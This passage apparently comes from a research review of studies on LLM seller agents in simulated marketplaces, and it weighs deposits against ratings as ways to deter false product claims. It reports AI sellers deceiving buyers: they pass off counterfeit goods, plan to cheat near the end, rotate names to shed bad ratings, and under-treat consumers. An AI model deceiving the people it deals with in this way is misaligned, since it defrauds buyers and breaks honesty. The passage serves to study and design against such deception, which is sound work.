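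### A deposit behind each claim

Sellers can also back a claim with a deposit, which they lose if the claim is false. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o.

A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a bad one cost $2. A seller that passed off a bad product as good therefore earned $6 instead of $4. In some markets, sellers could attach an $8 deposit to a claim, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge it. If the buyer challenges false claims with probability p, a seller that attaches a deposit to a false claim earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, so it earns more by being honest when p is above one-quarter.

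With ratings alone, about 46 of 357 sales in a typical run were counterfeit, or 13 percent. With both ratings and deposits, 14 of 462 were counterfeit, or 3 percent. When the researchers asked sellers in the ratings-only markets about their plans, every seller intended to cheat near the end.

However, this wasn't a fair test of ratings, because buyers had more money than they could spend. They bought everything on offer, so a bad rating never lost a seller a sale, and the most profitable strategy was to cheat every time. The GPT-4o sellers cheated far less often, perhaps because they were told that buyers had limited budgets.

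Experiments with human buyers also suggest that deposits help. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, report that deposits limited deception by AI sellers in a marketplace with 250 human participants. In a similar marketplace in *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), sellers could change their brand names for free after every round. A new name erased a seller's bad rating, but the seller could still lose a deposit because it was tied to the claim rather than the name. The paper also reports that deposits raised sales nearly twice as much as ratings did, but that ratio doesn't mean much because it compares having a deposit with having one more net positive rating.

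In Karten, Crow and Jin's *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a single dishonest operator ran up to nine of twelve used-car sellers. It retired any name whose rating fell below 0.3 and replaced it with a new one rated 0.8. With nine false sellers, fraud took 10 to 17 percent of revenue, and buyers made about six bids a round, compared with ten when there were three false sellers. The honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings, but buyers didn't use that information consistently. In a market with six false sellers, telling buyers to be suspicious cut those sellers' share by about 30 percent. The operator was designed to cheat, so the experiment tested the buyers and the rating system, not whether sellers would choose to be honest.

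A deposit system works only if someone can decide whether a seller's claim was true. In these experiments the computer had the correct answer, but a real marketplace would have to pay for inspections or rely on a jury, and wrongly ruling a claim false would take money from an honest seller.

### From simulated markets to real ones

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings without asking the employees to approve the deals. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports 186 deals among 69 employees, worth over $4,000 in total. But the employees would see one another again, so the project is weak evidence about a market of strangers.

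The simulated complaints are probably the least realistic part of Yang and colleagues' study. Their rating works only if misled buyers complain noticeably more often than satisfied ones. That is plausible when a jacket leaks or a shop won't take back a heater, but much less so when a product is falsely called "organic" or "clinically tested", since a misled buyer may be as satisfied as anyone else. A marketplace would need to inspect some products itself to catch such false claims.

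Real businesses also choose their agents' goals, which the researchers assigned in these experiments. One sentence in the prompt moved Erlei and Meub's experts from nearly always under-treating consumers to almost never doing so, and the business that writes that sentence keeps the profit from fraud. The note that made Yang and colleagues' sellers more honest was also in the seller's own prompt. A marketplace could add the note if it hosts the agents, but otherwise it controls only the rating, and a dishonest business could leave the note out or tell its agent to exploit the forgiven margin.

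A business can also respond to a penalty that its agent ignores. Suppose a shop's rating falls because its chatbot keeps telling customers that they have sixty days to return a heater. The chatbot may not connect the lower rating with that answer, but the manager can read the complaints and correct the returns page. The experiments left this step out because the researchers fixed the prompts and no human seller could lose money. A more realistic test would let shopkeepers write and revise their agents' instructions, pay them according to sales, and vary how much a false claim costs them. This would show whether shopkeepers make their agents more honest or only make the false claims harder to detect.
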